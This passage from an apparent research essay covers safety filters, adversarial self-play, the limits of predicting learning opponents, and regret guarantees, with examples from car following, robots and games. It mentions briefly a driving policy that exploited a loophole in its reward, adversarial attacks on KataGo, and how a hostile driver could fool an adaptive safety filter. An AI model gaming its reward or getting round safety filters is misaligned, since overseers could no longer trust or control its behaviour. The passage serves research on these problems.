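Suppose one car is following another, both at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The driver behind takes 0.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 5 m/s². The car in front can brake at up to 8 m/s². A car braking at a rate b from speed v travels a distance of v²/(2b) before it stops.

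- The follower covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m before braking and 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m while braking, a total of 50 m.
- The leader stops in 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m.
- The follower therefore needs a gap of at least 50 − 25 = 25 m.

Here the disturbance is the leader's braking, and a gap of 25 m is the edge of the safe set at this speed. A filter can leave the driving policy in control at larger gaps and brake when the policy is about to let the gap fall below 25 m.

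Now suppose the leader can brake at 10 m/s². It stops in 20 m, so the safe gap is 30 m. A follower keeping a 25 m gap would hit the leader at about 7 m/s, or 25 km/h. The proof that 25 m is enough is valid, but it assumes the leader can't brake harder than 8 m/s².

The example is a simplified form of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye. The full formula, given in *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020), also allows for the following car speeding up during the response time. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² for that half-second, the safe gap rises from 25 m to about 29 m. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs of the RSS rules for cars driving in the same direction and towards each other.

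Choosing the leader's braking limit is harder. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) cites figures of 6.5 and 6.0 m/s² for emergency braking, which would reduce the gap in this example to 19 or 17 m. *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors* (2025) instead considers a leader that stops instantly, as it might in a crash. The gap would then have to be the full 50 m.

Always assuming the worst isn't practical, because a larger set of disturbances means a smaller safe set. Hsu and colleagues recall early driverless cars that couldn't find a safe moment to merge onto a busy highway and took the next exit instead. Engineers therefore try to agree on what to assume. The IEEE, a professional body that writes technical standards, has published one on the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users, and amended it in 2025 to cover more lane changes and more types of road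 user. Jack Weast, who worked on the standard, told Fierce Electronics, in *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*, that they had to give up on perfect safety because it would have meant cars driving at 5 mph or not at all.

Shared assumptions suit roads because most drivers want to avoid a crash. An enemy would look for behaviour that the standard leaves out, so the unmodelled-move objection still applies. Some filters adjust D to the behaviour they observe, to avoid excessive caution. Hsu and colleagues note that these filters usually lose their guarantee unless engineers make further assumptions about the people involved. For example, a hostile driver could brake gently for a week, until the filter allowed a smaller gap, and then brake hard.

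### Self-play inside a filter

Even a perfect filter might make an agent easier to beat by preventing it from taking risks. For a single agent with no opponent, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a standard learning algorithm trained inside a perfect filter can eventually do as well as the best policy that never fails.

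Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, extended the result to two-player zero-sum games in September 2026. A perfect filter, in their definition, leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one. An action counts as safe only if it keeps the player in its safe set whatever the opponent does. They proved that if two policies form a Nash equilibrium of the game with filters, then the same policies, run through the same filters, form an equilibrium of the original game among safe policies. The argument is short:

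1. Suppose a player could do better in the original game by switching to some other safe policy.
2. The filter would leave all of that policy's actions unchanged.
3. So the player could have made the same switch in the filtered game and gained just as much.
4. But nobody can gain by switching at an equilibrium of the filtered game, so there is no such policy.

The theorem requires both sides to be safety-aware, meaning that they use only safe policies. Suppose an opponent can sprint for the finishing line with a 5% chance of falling over. No safe policy includes that sprint, so the theorem doesn't rule out the filtered agent losing to an opponent who tries it. The agent's own safety doesn't depend on this condition, because a perfect filter would keep it from failing even against a reckless opponent, as long as the model includes the opponent's actions. In a war, the theorem's guarantee against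 being outplayed would therefore apply only if the enemy accepted similar limits.

Wu and colleagues tested the idea on four-legged robots playing a touchdown game on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres. Each robot tries to cross the other's line first, and loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Whichever robot was closing in faster is judged to have caused the collision. They first trained a filter, then trained the playing policies against each other with the filter in place, using older versions as opponents 35% of the time.

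They compared this method with others that teach safety and winning together, either by ending a training game at the first violation or by deducting points for violations. They also added the same filter to agents already trained with those other methods. Both robots had the same task in one version of the game, while in another version one robot attacked and the other defended.

| Method | Wins, same task | Games without a violation, same task | Wins, attack and defence | Games without a violation, attack and defence |
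|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter during training and play | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| End game at a violation | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| The same, filter added later | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Deduct points for violations | 52.8% | 75.9% | 51.4% | 68.9% |
| The same, filter added later | 53.5% | 89.2% | 41.6% | 76.6% |

Adding a filter after training can make an agent perform much worse. In the attack-and-defence game, it cut one method's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0% without making the robot any safer. Wu and colleagues explain that a policy trained without the filter keeps proposing unsafe actions, so the filter keeps interrupting it. An engineer who plans to bound a policy from outside may therefore still have to retrain it.

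The filtered agents also seemed hard to exploit. In the game where both robots had the same task, the strongest opponent in the test pool won 11 more games per hundred than it lost against them, compared with 54 to 75 more against agents trained by the other methods. The pool included reckless agents with no filter, so this is some evidence beyond what the theorem covers. But nobody trained an opponent to beat the finished agent, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo, so the true exploitability could be much higher than the 0.11 (11 games per hundred) measured here.

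A real robot then played against a human, with ten trials in each role. The filtered robot scored in seven attacks and held the human off until time ran out in seven defences. It avoided violations in eight attacks and nine defences. The best of the four other methods tested, which ended training games at a violation, scored five touchdowns and defended successfully six times. The samples are small, but the human used moves the robot had never met in training, and moved fastest on average against the filtered robot.

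### Filters that are themselves learned

The simulated robots broke a safety rule in at least one game in ten. A perfect filter would have prevented every violation, but nobody can compute one for a machine this complicated. The exact calculation needs a value for every combination of the state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put its practical limit at about six continuous variables. With 100 grid points per variable, six variables need 10^12 values. The robots' filter takes in 62 numbers, which would need 10^124 values.

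Wu and colleagues therefore used neural networks to approximate the calculation. One network learned to keep the robot safe, another to make it fail, and a third to estimate the value of each situation. Because the filter is now also trained adversarially, it may have rare weaknesses too. Hsu and colleagues state that filters which rely on such learned estimates come with no guarantees. Statistical guarantees are possible if training and use draw on the same distribution of situations, but an adapting opponent has an incentive to change that distribution.

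A learned policy can sometimes be used without being trusted. A "rollout" filter simulates each proposed action, with a fallback policy taking over afterwards, and allows the action only if the agent ends up somewhere known to be safe. The fallback can be a neural network, because the filter checks the result of each simulation. Oh and colleagues tested this filter on a simulated wheeled robot among walls and pillars, and compared it with a filter that relied on a learned value estimate. Over five training runs on each of two tasks, the rollout filter allowed no violations. The value-based filter allowed some, though fewer than either of two standard methods without a filter.

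The rollout filter worked because the simulator was accurate and the robot was safe once it stopped. Stopping is much less useful when an opponent is trying to hit the robot. When the simulator is learned, the limits on the disturbance may also come from data. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), for example, sets up the safety game inside a learned model and uses data to limit how far the disturbance can push the model's predictions. An opponent that behaves unlike anything in the data could push the predictions beyond that limit.

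Wu and colleagues leave open what can be guaranteed with an imperfect filter. Learned parts don't make a guarantee impossible, but their errors have to appear in it. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, did this kind of accounting in July 2026 for a driving planner, using a learned attacker instead of a filter. They trained a traffic model to make up to two nearby vehicles drive in ways that cause trouble for an existing planner, froze it, and then retrained the planner against it. Their theorem compares the new planner's worst-case score with the best worst-case score of any planner that stays close to the original. The gap is at most the sum of four terms:

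- how far the learned attacker falls short of the most damaging attacker of its type;
- how far the new planner falls short of the best response to the learned attacker;
- the coverage gap, which is the extra harm that attacks outside the learned type could do;
- a drift term, because the attacker stays frozen while the planner changes.

The drift term can easily be much larger than the others. Suppose a trip has ten steps, each scoring between −1 and 1, so total scores run from −10 to 10. If retraining can shift the planner's choice probabilities by up to 0.01 at each step, the drift term is 2.2 points. If it can shift them by up to 0.1, the term is 22 points, which is more than the whole range of scores, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

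Training can shrink the first two terms, and keeping the planner close to the original shrinks the drift term. The coverage gap is the hardest to estimate. Nie and colleagues bound it by 2Uη, where U is the largest possible total score (10 in this example) and η is the probability that the worst possible attacker would use an attack the learned one can't produce. If η were 0.2, the gap could be up to 4 points. But calculating η requires knowing the worst attacker, and the learned attacker was used because nobody can find the worst one. An attack by three vehicles wouldn't appear in any of the four terms, because the theorem covers attacks by at most two.

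Retraining raised the planner's score on a benchmark of rare, difficult traffic situations from 34.89 to 40.70 out of 100. In a separate test, hostile traffic lowered its score by 3.14 points, compared with 4.15 for the original planner. Nie and colleagues say the retrained planner still has no formal safety guarantee on the road.

### Crises and other failures that are hard to define

Someone also has to specify which states the filter should count as failures. This is easy for falling over or leaving a field, but much harder for an instruction such as "don't escalate the crisis". If a warship turns towards a rival's coast, the rival may take it for a routine patrol or the start of a blockade. Whether the turn is a failure depends on what the rival's leaders believe, so the state x would have to include their beliefs. Nobody can measure those reliably, let alone write down how they will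 change after each move.

There may also be no safe set to stay in. If D includes a rival that attacks for reasons of its own, no action is certain to prevent a war. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues faced the same difficulty on the road, where a car boxed in on all sides can't stop the others from hitting it. They changed the goal so that an RSS car must never cause an accident, though it doesn't have to avoid every one. Formulas based on the legal duty of care define "cause". If every car followed the rules, there would be no accidents.

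A military counterpart might be a rule never to fire first. However, a rule based on blame needs a standard of blame that both sides accept. Drivers have traffic law, and Wu and colleagues' robots had a rule about closing speed, but states in a crisis often disagree about who started it. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues that even on the road, RSS can assign responsibility badly when a driver departs from the prescribed response and other road users benefit.

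Engineers can still enforce narrower limits that sensors can check. They could keep an agent's aircraft at least 20 km from a border, or give the agent no connection to any weapon. Limits like these rule out some routes to war whatever the policy has learned. But the agent could still jam a radar from 21 km away or ignore a message from the other side, and either action could make the crisis worse without breaking either limit.

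## Can anyone predict a learning opponent, or the outcome of training?

A navy that could predict how a rival would react to each of its moves would have less need for fixed limits such as a 20 km line. But the rival may also be learning to predict the navy, and each side's predictions change the behaviour the other is trying to predict. Predicting the outcome of a self-play run before it starts is easier in one respect, because nobody is trying to prove the developer's forecast wrong.

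### An opponent that can run your predictor

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 if the faces match and loses 1 if they differ. Choosing a face at random with equal probability guarantees an average of 0, and no policy guarantees more.

Suppose the matcher tries to do better by using a program that predicts the opponent's next face from the history and shows the same one. If the program is deterministic and the opponent has a copy, the opponent can run it on the same history, see what the matcher will show, and show the other face. The matcher then loses every round, however sophisticated the program is. Logicians call this kind of proof a diagonal argument. Wang and colleagues' attack on KataGo worked partly in this way, since the adversary's search used KataGo's own network to predict its likely reply.

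No rule can learn to predict every possible opponent, even if it forecasts probabilities instead of definite moves. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, considers any rule that uses the history of play to forecast the probability of heads. An opponent can show tails whenever the forecast is above 1/2, and heads otherwise, so every forecast misses the true probability by at least 1/2.

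However, a matcher can still break even on average by flipping a fair coin instead of predicting. The diagonal opponent also needs to know the forecasting rule and have enough computing power to run it, so keeping the rule secret also helps the matcher. The argument rules out a universal predictor, but two players who have never seen each other's programs might still learn to predict each other.

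### Learning with a grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that players can learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs are compatible with the policies the others really use. In their model, the players repeat the same game forever and know their own payoffs. Each starts with beliefs about the others' policies, updates them by Bayes' rule and does whatever looks best given those beliefs. When the condition holds, the players also end up close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

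A grain of truth is enough to meet the condition, meaning that each player gives some positive probability, however small, to what the others really do. Suppose a player thinks there are 999 chances in 1,000 that the opponent is flipping a fair coin, and 1 in 1,000 that the opponent is alternating heads and tails. If the opponent does alternate, the odds of alternation double every round. The two theories are about equally likely after 10 rounds, and alternation has a probability of 99.9% after 20. But if the opponent keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, the player rules out alternation in the second round, leaving only the coin theory. The player then forecasts a 50% chance of heads forever, although the opponent's every move is predictable.

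There is also a limit on how badly such a player can predict. If the player gave the opponent's true policy a prior probability of w, its forecast for any sequence of moves is at least w times that sequence's true probability. If each halving of probability counts as one bit of surprise, then over the whole infinite game the player has at most log₂(1/w) bits more surprise than someone who knew the policy from the start. With w = 1/1,000, that is about 10 bits. But the surprises can come at any time, so an opponent who plays uneventfully for a year and then attacks may be well within the limit.

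Beliefs that contain a grain of truth are much harder to find when every player chooses a best response to such beliefs. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example based on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player thinks the other will cooperate until some unknown date, or until provoked, and defect from then on. The best reply is to cooperate until the other's defection seems close and then defect, which is a policy of the same kind. Each player's actual policy is therefore among those the other considers possible. But if the players also consider tit-for-tat possible, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer among the policies they consider.

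### Why cautious beliefs can fail

You might hope to fix this by considering a wide enough range of opponents. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proved that for many games this can't work, because no beliefs meet all three of these conditions:

- **Learnability:** if both players use policies that their opponents consider possible, their forecasts become accurate.
- **Consistency:** each player has a best response, or very nearly one, among the policies the opponent considers possible.
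- **Diversity:** a player who considers a policy possible also considers simple variations on it, such as the same policy with heads and tails swapped, and at least one non-random version of any random policy.

The proof uses what Nachbar calls an "evil twin". In matching pennies, the evil twin of a deterministic policy is an opposing policy that beats it every round. Diversity means the player considers the twin a possible opponent, and learnability means the player would learn to predict it. But a player who predicted the twin would see that the original policy was a bad choice, so it can't have been a best response to the player's beliefs.

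For example, suppose each player believes that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability. The best reply is to estimate that probability and show one face with certainty, switching whenever the estimate crosses the break-even point. So each player is sure that the other has a fixed probability of showing heads, but neither does. The same problem arises when players limit the complexity of the opponents they prepare for. If both prepare for every opponent below some level of complexity, the best reply is above that level, so neither is prepared for what the other will do. In the published version of the earlier paper, Nachbar (1997) concludes that in many games each player will choose a policy that the opponent was certain would not appear.

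The theorem covers impatient players in any game where neither side has an action that is at least as good as all the others whatever the opponent does, which excludes the Prisoner's Dilemma. It holds for matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games however patient the players are. Nachbar claims only that caution isn't enough to ensure successful prediction, not that prediction has to fail in practice.

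Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming anything about the breadth of the players' beliefs. They start with a two-player zero-sum game, such as matching pennies, in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomize over all their actions. They add a small random amount to each payoff before play begins, and each player sees only their own payoffs. Both players are perfectly rational and learn only from the moves they observe. If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost every set of payoffs at least one player never learns to predict the other, and the players don't get close to a Nash equilibrium.

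The reason is easiest to see when players care only about the current round:

1. A perfectly rational player randomises only if both faces have exactly the same expected value. Suppose the player who wants a mismatch gets 1.03 for showing tails against heads, 1 for showing heads against tails, and nothing for a match. The two faces are equally good only if the other player shows heads with a probability of exactly 1/2.03, or about 0.4926.
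2. A forecast depends on the history so far. Ten rounds have 4^10 possible histories, or about a million, so there are at most that many possible forecasts for the eleventh round. The chance that a randomly drawn payoff exactly fits one of them is zero.
3. Both players therefore show one face for certain. If both could predict this, the player who was about to lose would switch.
4. So at least one of them must be making a bad forecast.

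Foster and Young extend the proof to players who plan ahead, but their result depends on perfect rationality. A player willing to lose a thousandth of a point could randomise freely, and self-play agents trained with a bonus for randomness do something similar. Nachbar's theorem depends less on perfect rationality because it also covers players who randomise and whose choices are only nearly optimal.

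### Reflective oracles

Two programs that predict each other by simulation can run forever, because the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on. Leike and colleagues avoid this with a reflective oracle. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a certain type of question. A reflective oracle answers whether a given program, which may itself consult the oracle, outputs 1 with a probability greater than a given number p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle can answer at random.

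This exception defeats the diagonal argument. A program could ask the oracle whether the program is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then output the less likely one. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by flipping a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so neither answer is wrong. The oracle and the program then behave like players at the equilibrium of matching pennies, who also choose by a fair coin flip.

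Leike and colleagues then take all the policies that a program with access to one such oracle could carry out. This set contains every policy an ordinary computer could follow, as well as best responses to beliefs about the set itself, so players whose beliefs cover the whole set have a grain of truth. Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply because some of the set's random policies have no non-random version in the set. Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply either, partly because programs can't describe arbitrary real-valued payoffs, and partly because the oracle's answers can influence the players' beliefs just enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

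No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly, but at least one such oracle is limit-computable. This means a program can produce a series of guesses that converges on the oracle's answers, though nobody can tell how close the latest guess is.

### Learning an unknown game

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) note that the 2016 paper, which two of them co-wrote, did not fully prove its claim about Kalai and Lehrer's problem. They supply the missing proof in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. If Bayesian players know the game, share a reflective oracle and repeat the game forever, they come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, very impatient players end up showing each face about half the time.

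Bayesian players who don't know what game they are playing can keep using strategies they could improve on. Leike and colleagues describe two players who do not know that they are playing matching pennies. One repeats heads, heads, tails and the other always shows heads, so the matcher wins two rounds in three. Each could do better by changing, but both strongly believe that any change would lead to a reward of 0 forever, so they never test this belief or find out that it is false.

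Thompson sampling adds enough exploration to prevent this. It works like this:

1. The agent gives a probability to every environment that a program with the oracle could produce. The other players count as part of the environment.
2. It draws one environment at random according to those probabilities.
3. It follows the best policy for that environment, for long enough to cover most of the future rewards it cares about.
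4. It updates the probabilities using what it has observed, and returns to step 2.

Wyeth and colleagues show that if every player does this, then in any computable game the probability that each player's policy is within ε of a best response tends to 1, for every ε above 0. The players don't need to know the rules, how many opponents they have, or even that they have any. This is the most general positive result on learning to play against other learners in an unknown game, but it has a serious drawback.

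The theorem's most obvious weakness is that it gives no rate of convergence, so nobody can work out whether an agent would need a thousand rounds or vastly more. The surprise limit suggests how slow learning could be. A typical prior of this kind gives an environment a probability of 2^−K if the shortest program for it is K bits long. An opponent whose shortest description takes a million bits could then cause up to a million bits of surprise, at any time. The agents are also only limit-computable, so a real machine could run only an approximation of unknown accuracy.

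The agents also share one oracle, and every opponent's policy has to be in the set that the oracle defines. Wyeth and colleagues admit that a shared oracle is hard to justify as a model of people, although they suggest it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The assumption is more natural in self-play, where both sides often run the same network, than in a war between states that know little about each other's software.

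"Best response" here also means only the best the agent can do from the position it has already reached. If an experiment on the first day destroys the agent's forces and every later policy scores 0, the agent counts as playing a best response from then on. Leike and colleagues also point out that agents typically don't learn what their opponents would have done in situations that never arose. A country that has never crossed a rival's red line may predict the rival's daily behaviour perfectly and still not know how the rival would respond if the line were crossed.

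### Chaos in training

In self-play, a developer can see both players, so secret payoffs and hidden programs are no obstacle. The difficulty is that the learning process itself can be very irregular. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied two players learning rock-paper-scissors. The model is a form of what biologists call the replicator equation. At each moment, the probability p of a throw changes at the rate

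p × (the throw's expected payoff − the player's average payoff)

so throws that do better than average become more common.

In the zero-sum version, the six probabilities (three for each player) keep changing, but their product stays the same. If both players start by choosing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the product is 1/1,024. At the equilibrium, where both players choose each throw a third of the time, it is 1/729, so these learners can never reach the equilibrium.

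If a tie scores 0, they circle the equilibrium in a regular pattern. If a tie instead gives one player a small gain at the other's expense, the motion can become chaotic, depending on where they start. In a chaotic system, small errors in a forecast grow exponentially. If an observer's error doubles every 10 updates, an initial error of one part in a million makes the forecast useless after about 200 updates. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 100 updates.

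Imperfect memory does not always make learners' behavior orderly. According to *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, learners who gradually forget past results can settle into repeating cycles, switch between calm and erratic periods, or behave chaotically.

Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021) proved in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* that replicator learning in games with a finite table of payoffs can approximate any dynamical system. As an example, they built a game in which the learners' probabilities reproduce the Lorenz system, the simplified weather model behind the phrase "butterfly effect". These learners' average regret still tends to zero, so low regret doesn't make a learner's path predictable.

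But an observer may be able to predict long-run averages without predicting the path of learning. In zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, each throw makes up a third of the total in the long run even when learning is chaotic, so an observer can forecast the average score accurately. Foster and Young make a similar point about their theorem, which rules out good forecasts by the players but allows an outsider to see regular averages.

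Outside zero-sum games, even the end point of learning may be unpredictable. *An Impossibility Theorem in Game Dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2023) proves that for some games, no rule that continuously maps the players' current probabilities to their next ones leads to a Nash equilibrium from every starting point. In the paper's example, the equilibria form a closed loop. Roughly speaking, a continuous rule can't pull every starting point onto that loop, just as you can't press a drumhead onto its rim without tearing it.

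That example is a special case that would fail if the payoffs changed slightly, and the team only conjectures that the result extends to ordinary games. For approximate equilibria, however, they prove a similar impossibility for a range of games, and this result still holds when the payoffs change slightly.

Neither this theorem nor the chaos results show that self-play in chess or Stratego is unpredictable. The loop can't occur in a two-player zero-sum game, and regularisation can damp the circling. If the software is deterministic, a developer can also repeat a run on the same machine with the same random seed and get the same network, even if the process is chaotic. This doesn't help with an agent that keeps learning during a conflict, because what it learns depends on the enemy's actions, which the developer can't repeat.

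### Forecasting strength from compute

Developers can forecast how strong an agent will be much more accurately than they can forecast how it will play. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained AlphaZero-style agents on Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. Until the agents approached perfect play, their ratings rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. Jones could also forecast results on larger boards from results on small ones.

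On the Elo scale, a player rated d points above an opponent should win a share of games equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 500-point gain per tenfold increase in compute means about 150 points per doubling. So without knowing any of an agent's moves, a forecaster can expect it to win about 70% of games against an otherwise similar agent with half the compute.

In 2022, Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros found similar patterns in Connect Four and Pentago, where strength grew as a power of network size and of compute. But their later work shows that a trend measured in one game may not hold in another, because in some games larger networks stopped improving or got worse. They link this to endgame positions being unusually common in the training data for those games, and suggest that larger networks concentrate on those positions at the expense of more important early ones.

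There is also some regularity in more open games, such as the partial convergence that Kumar and colleagues found in Core War.

A rating forecast predicts only an agent's results against a certain pool of opponents, not its worst-case performance. Tseng and colleagues' experiment with a Go-playing transformer suggests that worst-case performance may not improve as an agent gets stronger.

### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

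Arbital calls this combination of confidence about results and ignorance about moves "Vingean uncertainty", after the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge. Some of the ignorance is unavoidable, because if you could foresee every move of a stronger chess player, you could play those moves yourself and be just as strong.

To expect a win, you need to know what the agent is trying to achieve, that it is better at this than its opponent, and that the contest resembles the ones in which it showed its skill. Each of these can fail for a self-play agent:

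- The agent may be good at something other than what its designers wanted. The driving policy intended for Tartu, for example, exploited a loophole in its reward.
- Skill may not fit on a single scale. On the Elo scale, a player rated 2,000 points below its opponent should win about one game in 100,000. Going by its novice rank against people, Wang and colleagues' adversary should have lost practically every game to KataGo, but it won most of them.
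- The contest may change. An agent's rating in rock-paper-scissors is little help once its opponent can throw the well.

The inference is therefore most reliable when a strong agent meets an ordinary opponent in a familiar game, and least reliable against an enemy who has studied the agent and can choose where and how to fight. Such an enemy can make the same kind of inference and may avoid the contests in which the agent is stronger.

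### What would settle each question

Theorists have shown that a universal predictor of opponents is impossible, but they don't yet know whether real learning agents can predict each other well enough, for long enough, to be useful. A theorem could help if it gave a rate of convergence for agents that can run on a real computer without a shared oracle.

An experiment could test this more directly by having two learning agents with private payoffs play thousands of rounds. Before each round, each agent would record its probabilities for the other's next action. The experimenters would compare these forecasts with a simple forecast based on how often the opponent had chosen each action so far. If the agents' forecasts stayed clearly better while both sides kept adapting, the impossibility theorems would matter little over that length of time. The experimenters should then repeat the test with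 an opponent that can query its rival's predictor, because the diagonal argument suggests that forecasts will fail there first.

Developers could test whether the outcome of training is predictable by publishing forecasts before a large run and then training several agents from different random seeds. They would need to forecast both the agents' ratings against a fixed pool of opponents and the win rate of an adversary trained against each finished agent with a stated amount of compute. Jones's results suggest the ratings would be fairly easy to forecast in a familiar game. Nobody has shown that the adversary's win rate follows a similar trend. If it varied widely between seeds, developers would have to attack each finished agent separately to learn anything about its worst case.

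## What can be guaranteed against an arbitrary opponent in an unknown game

An agent that can't predict its opponent can still favour the actions that have done well so far. Some simple methods for doing this have guarantees that hold against every opponent, and they don't need a model of the opponent or the rules of the game. But the guarantees are relative to a benchmark, which can be very poor in a conflict.

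### Multiplicative weights

Suppose an agent has N actions and plays T rounds, with payoffs between 0 and 1. After each round it learns what each of its actions would have earned. The multiplicative-weights algorithm works like this:

1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. Choose an action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. Multiply each action's weight by e^(η × its payoff in that round), where η is a small positive number, and return to step 2.

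The agent's expected regret is then at most √(T ln N / 2) if η is √(8 ln N / T). The proof tracks the sum of the weights:

1. Let G be the total that the best single action would have earned. That action's final weight is e^(ηG), so the sum ends at least that high.
2. The sum starts at N. In each round its logarithm rises by at most η times the agent's expected payoff, plus η²/8.
3. If A is the agent's expected total, then ηG ≤ ln N + ηA + η²T/8.
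4. Rearranging gives G − A ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8, and the chosen η makes the right-hand side as small as possible.

With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is about 107 in total, or 0.011 a round, whatever the opponent does. With 20 actions it rises only to 122. *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* (Gravin, Peres and Sivan, 2016) proves that an opponent can force regret of this size, and that varying the learning rate η over time can't reduce it by more than a third.

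An agent that sees only its own payoff has to learn more slowly. The standard algorithm for that case, EXP3, has a regret bound of √(7TN ln N), which is about 1,270 in the same example, or 0.127 per round.

In a zero-sum game, low regret also guarantees a minimum average payoff. Against any mixture of opposing moves, at least one fixed action would have averaged V or more, so the agent averages at least V minus its regret per round. The agent doesn't need to know the opponent's moves in advance. Suppose only the opponent in rock-paper-scissors can throw the well, so V is −1/9. Payoffs now run from −1 to 1, which doubles the regret bound to about 0.015 a round over 10,000 rounds. An agent that starts with no information about the well therefore loses at most about 0.126 a round on average, while one that keeps playing the old uniform mixture can lose 0.333.

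### When the opponent reacts

Regret ignores how the opponent would have reacted if the agent had played the best fixed action all along.

Suppose the Prisoner's Dilemma is repeated and the opponent plays tit-for-tat, copying the agent's last choice. Confessing is better in any single round, so an agent using multiplicative weights ends up confessing nearly every time. The opponent then does the same, and each serves 7 years a round. The agent's regret is close to zero, because lying to an opponent who confesses would have meant 8 years. But if the agent had always lied, the opponent would have lied too, and the agent would have served only 2 years a round.

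Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a measure that includes the opponent's reactions:

policy regret = (total the best fixed action would have earned if played from the start, with the opponent reacting to it) − (total the player actually got)

In the example, always confessing has a policy regret of about 5 years a round. Always lying has none, but its ordinary regret is 1 year a round, because confessing to an opponent who lies would have led to a sentence of 1 year instead of 2. An agent that does well by one measure must therefore do badly by the other. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an opponent who adapts.

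Unfortunately, no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent who never forgives one particular first move:

1. Before the first round, the agent has some probability of choosing each action. With 10 actions, at least one has a probability of 10% or more.
2. If the agent starts with that action, the opponent makes every action cost 1 in every later round. Otherwise nothing ever costs anything.
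3. Over 10,000 rounds the agent's expected loss is at least about 1,000. If it had always played any other action, it would have lost nothing.

Policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The agent's ordinary regret is zero, because after the first move all its actions are equally bad.

The result is better if the opponent remembers only the last m rounds. The agent can then play each chosen action for a block of rounds and learn from the block's average payoff. The opponent still reacts to older moves for the first m rounds of a block, but after that the agent sees how it responds to the new action. Arora and colleagues show that policy regret then grows as T^(2/3), slower than T.

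This guarantee can still take many rounds to become useful. With 10 actions and an opponent who remembers only one round, combining the formula with EXP3 gives a bound of about 0.48 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.10 after a million. Assuming that opponents have short memories is also strange in international politics, where states can hold grudges for generations.

### Games with states

In most conflicts, each move changes the situation for the next, and Markov games model this. The game is played over K episodes of H steps each. At each step, both players see the current state and choose actions at the same time, and the payoff and next state depend on both actions. The game is "unknown" if the agent doesn't know how actions lead to new states and sees only the states and its own payoffs, not the opponent's actions.

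*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang et al., 2020) gave the first algorithm for this setting whose average result approaches at least the minimax value against any opponent. Over K episodes, its regret relative to that value grows at most as K^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound doesn't depend on how many actions the opponent has. The result also covers games with several players and partly shared interests, but it guarantees the agent only what it could get if all the others worked together against it.

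The minimax value can be a low target. In *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) imagine a long series of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who throws rock for the first half and paper for the second. The minimax value is 0, but always throwing paper would win half the rounds and tie the rest. Multiplicative weights would come close to that score because each round is a complete game.

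The number of episodes an agent needs to compete with the best fixed policy in hindsight can grow exponentially with the number of steps per episode. Tian and colleagues prove this with a game that works like a combination lock. The agent has to get H binary choices right in a row to earn the high payoff, and the opponent scrambles the states in between so that the agent can't use them to tell whether its choices were right. With 20 steps there are about a million combinations, and with 50 about 10^15. Over K episodes, the regret is at least of the order of the smaller of √(2^H × K) and K, so the agent may learn almost nothing useful until it has played about 2^H episodes.

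Seeing the opponent's actions is not enough to guarantee low regret. Liu, Wang and Jin prove a lower bound on regret over K episodes of the order of min(K, 2^H)/H, even when the opponent picks at random from H simple policies. If the opponent reveals its whole policy after every episode, the agent can keep its regret to the order of √K compared with the best policy that looks only at the current state. But an adversary would not reveal its policy, and they show that even if it did, the computation would be intractable in general.

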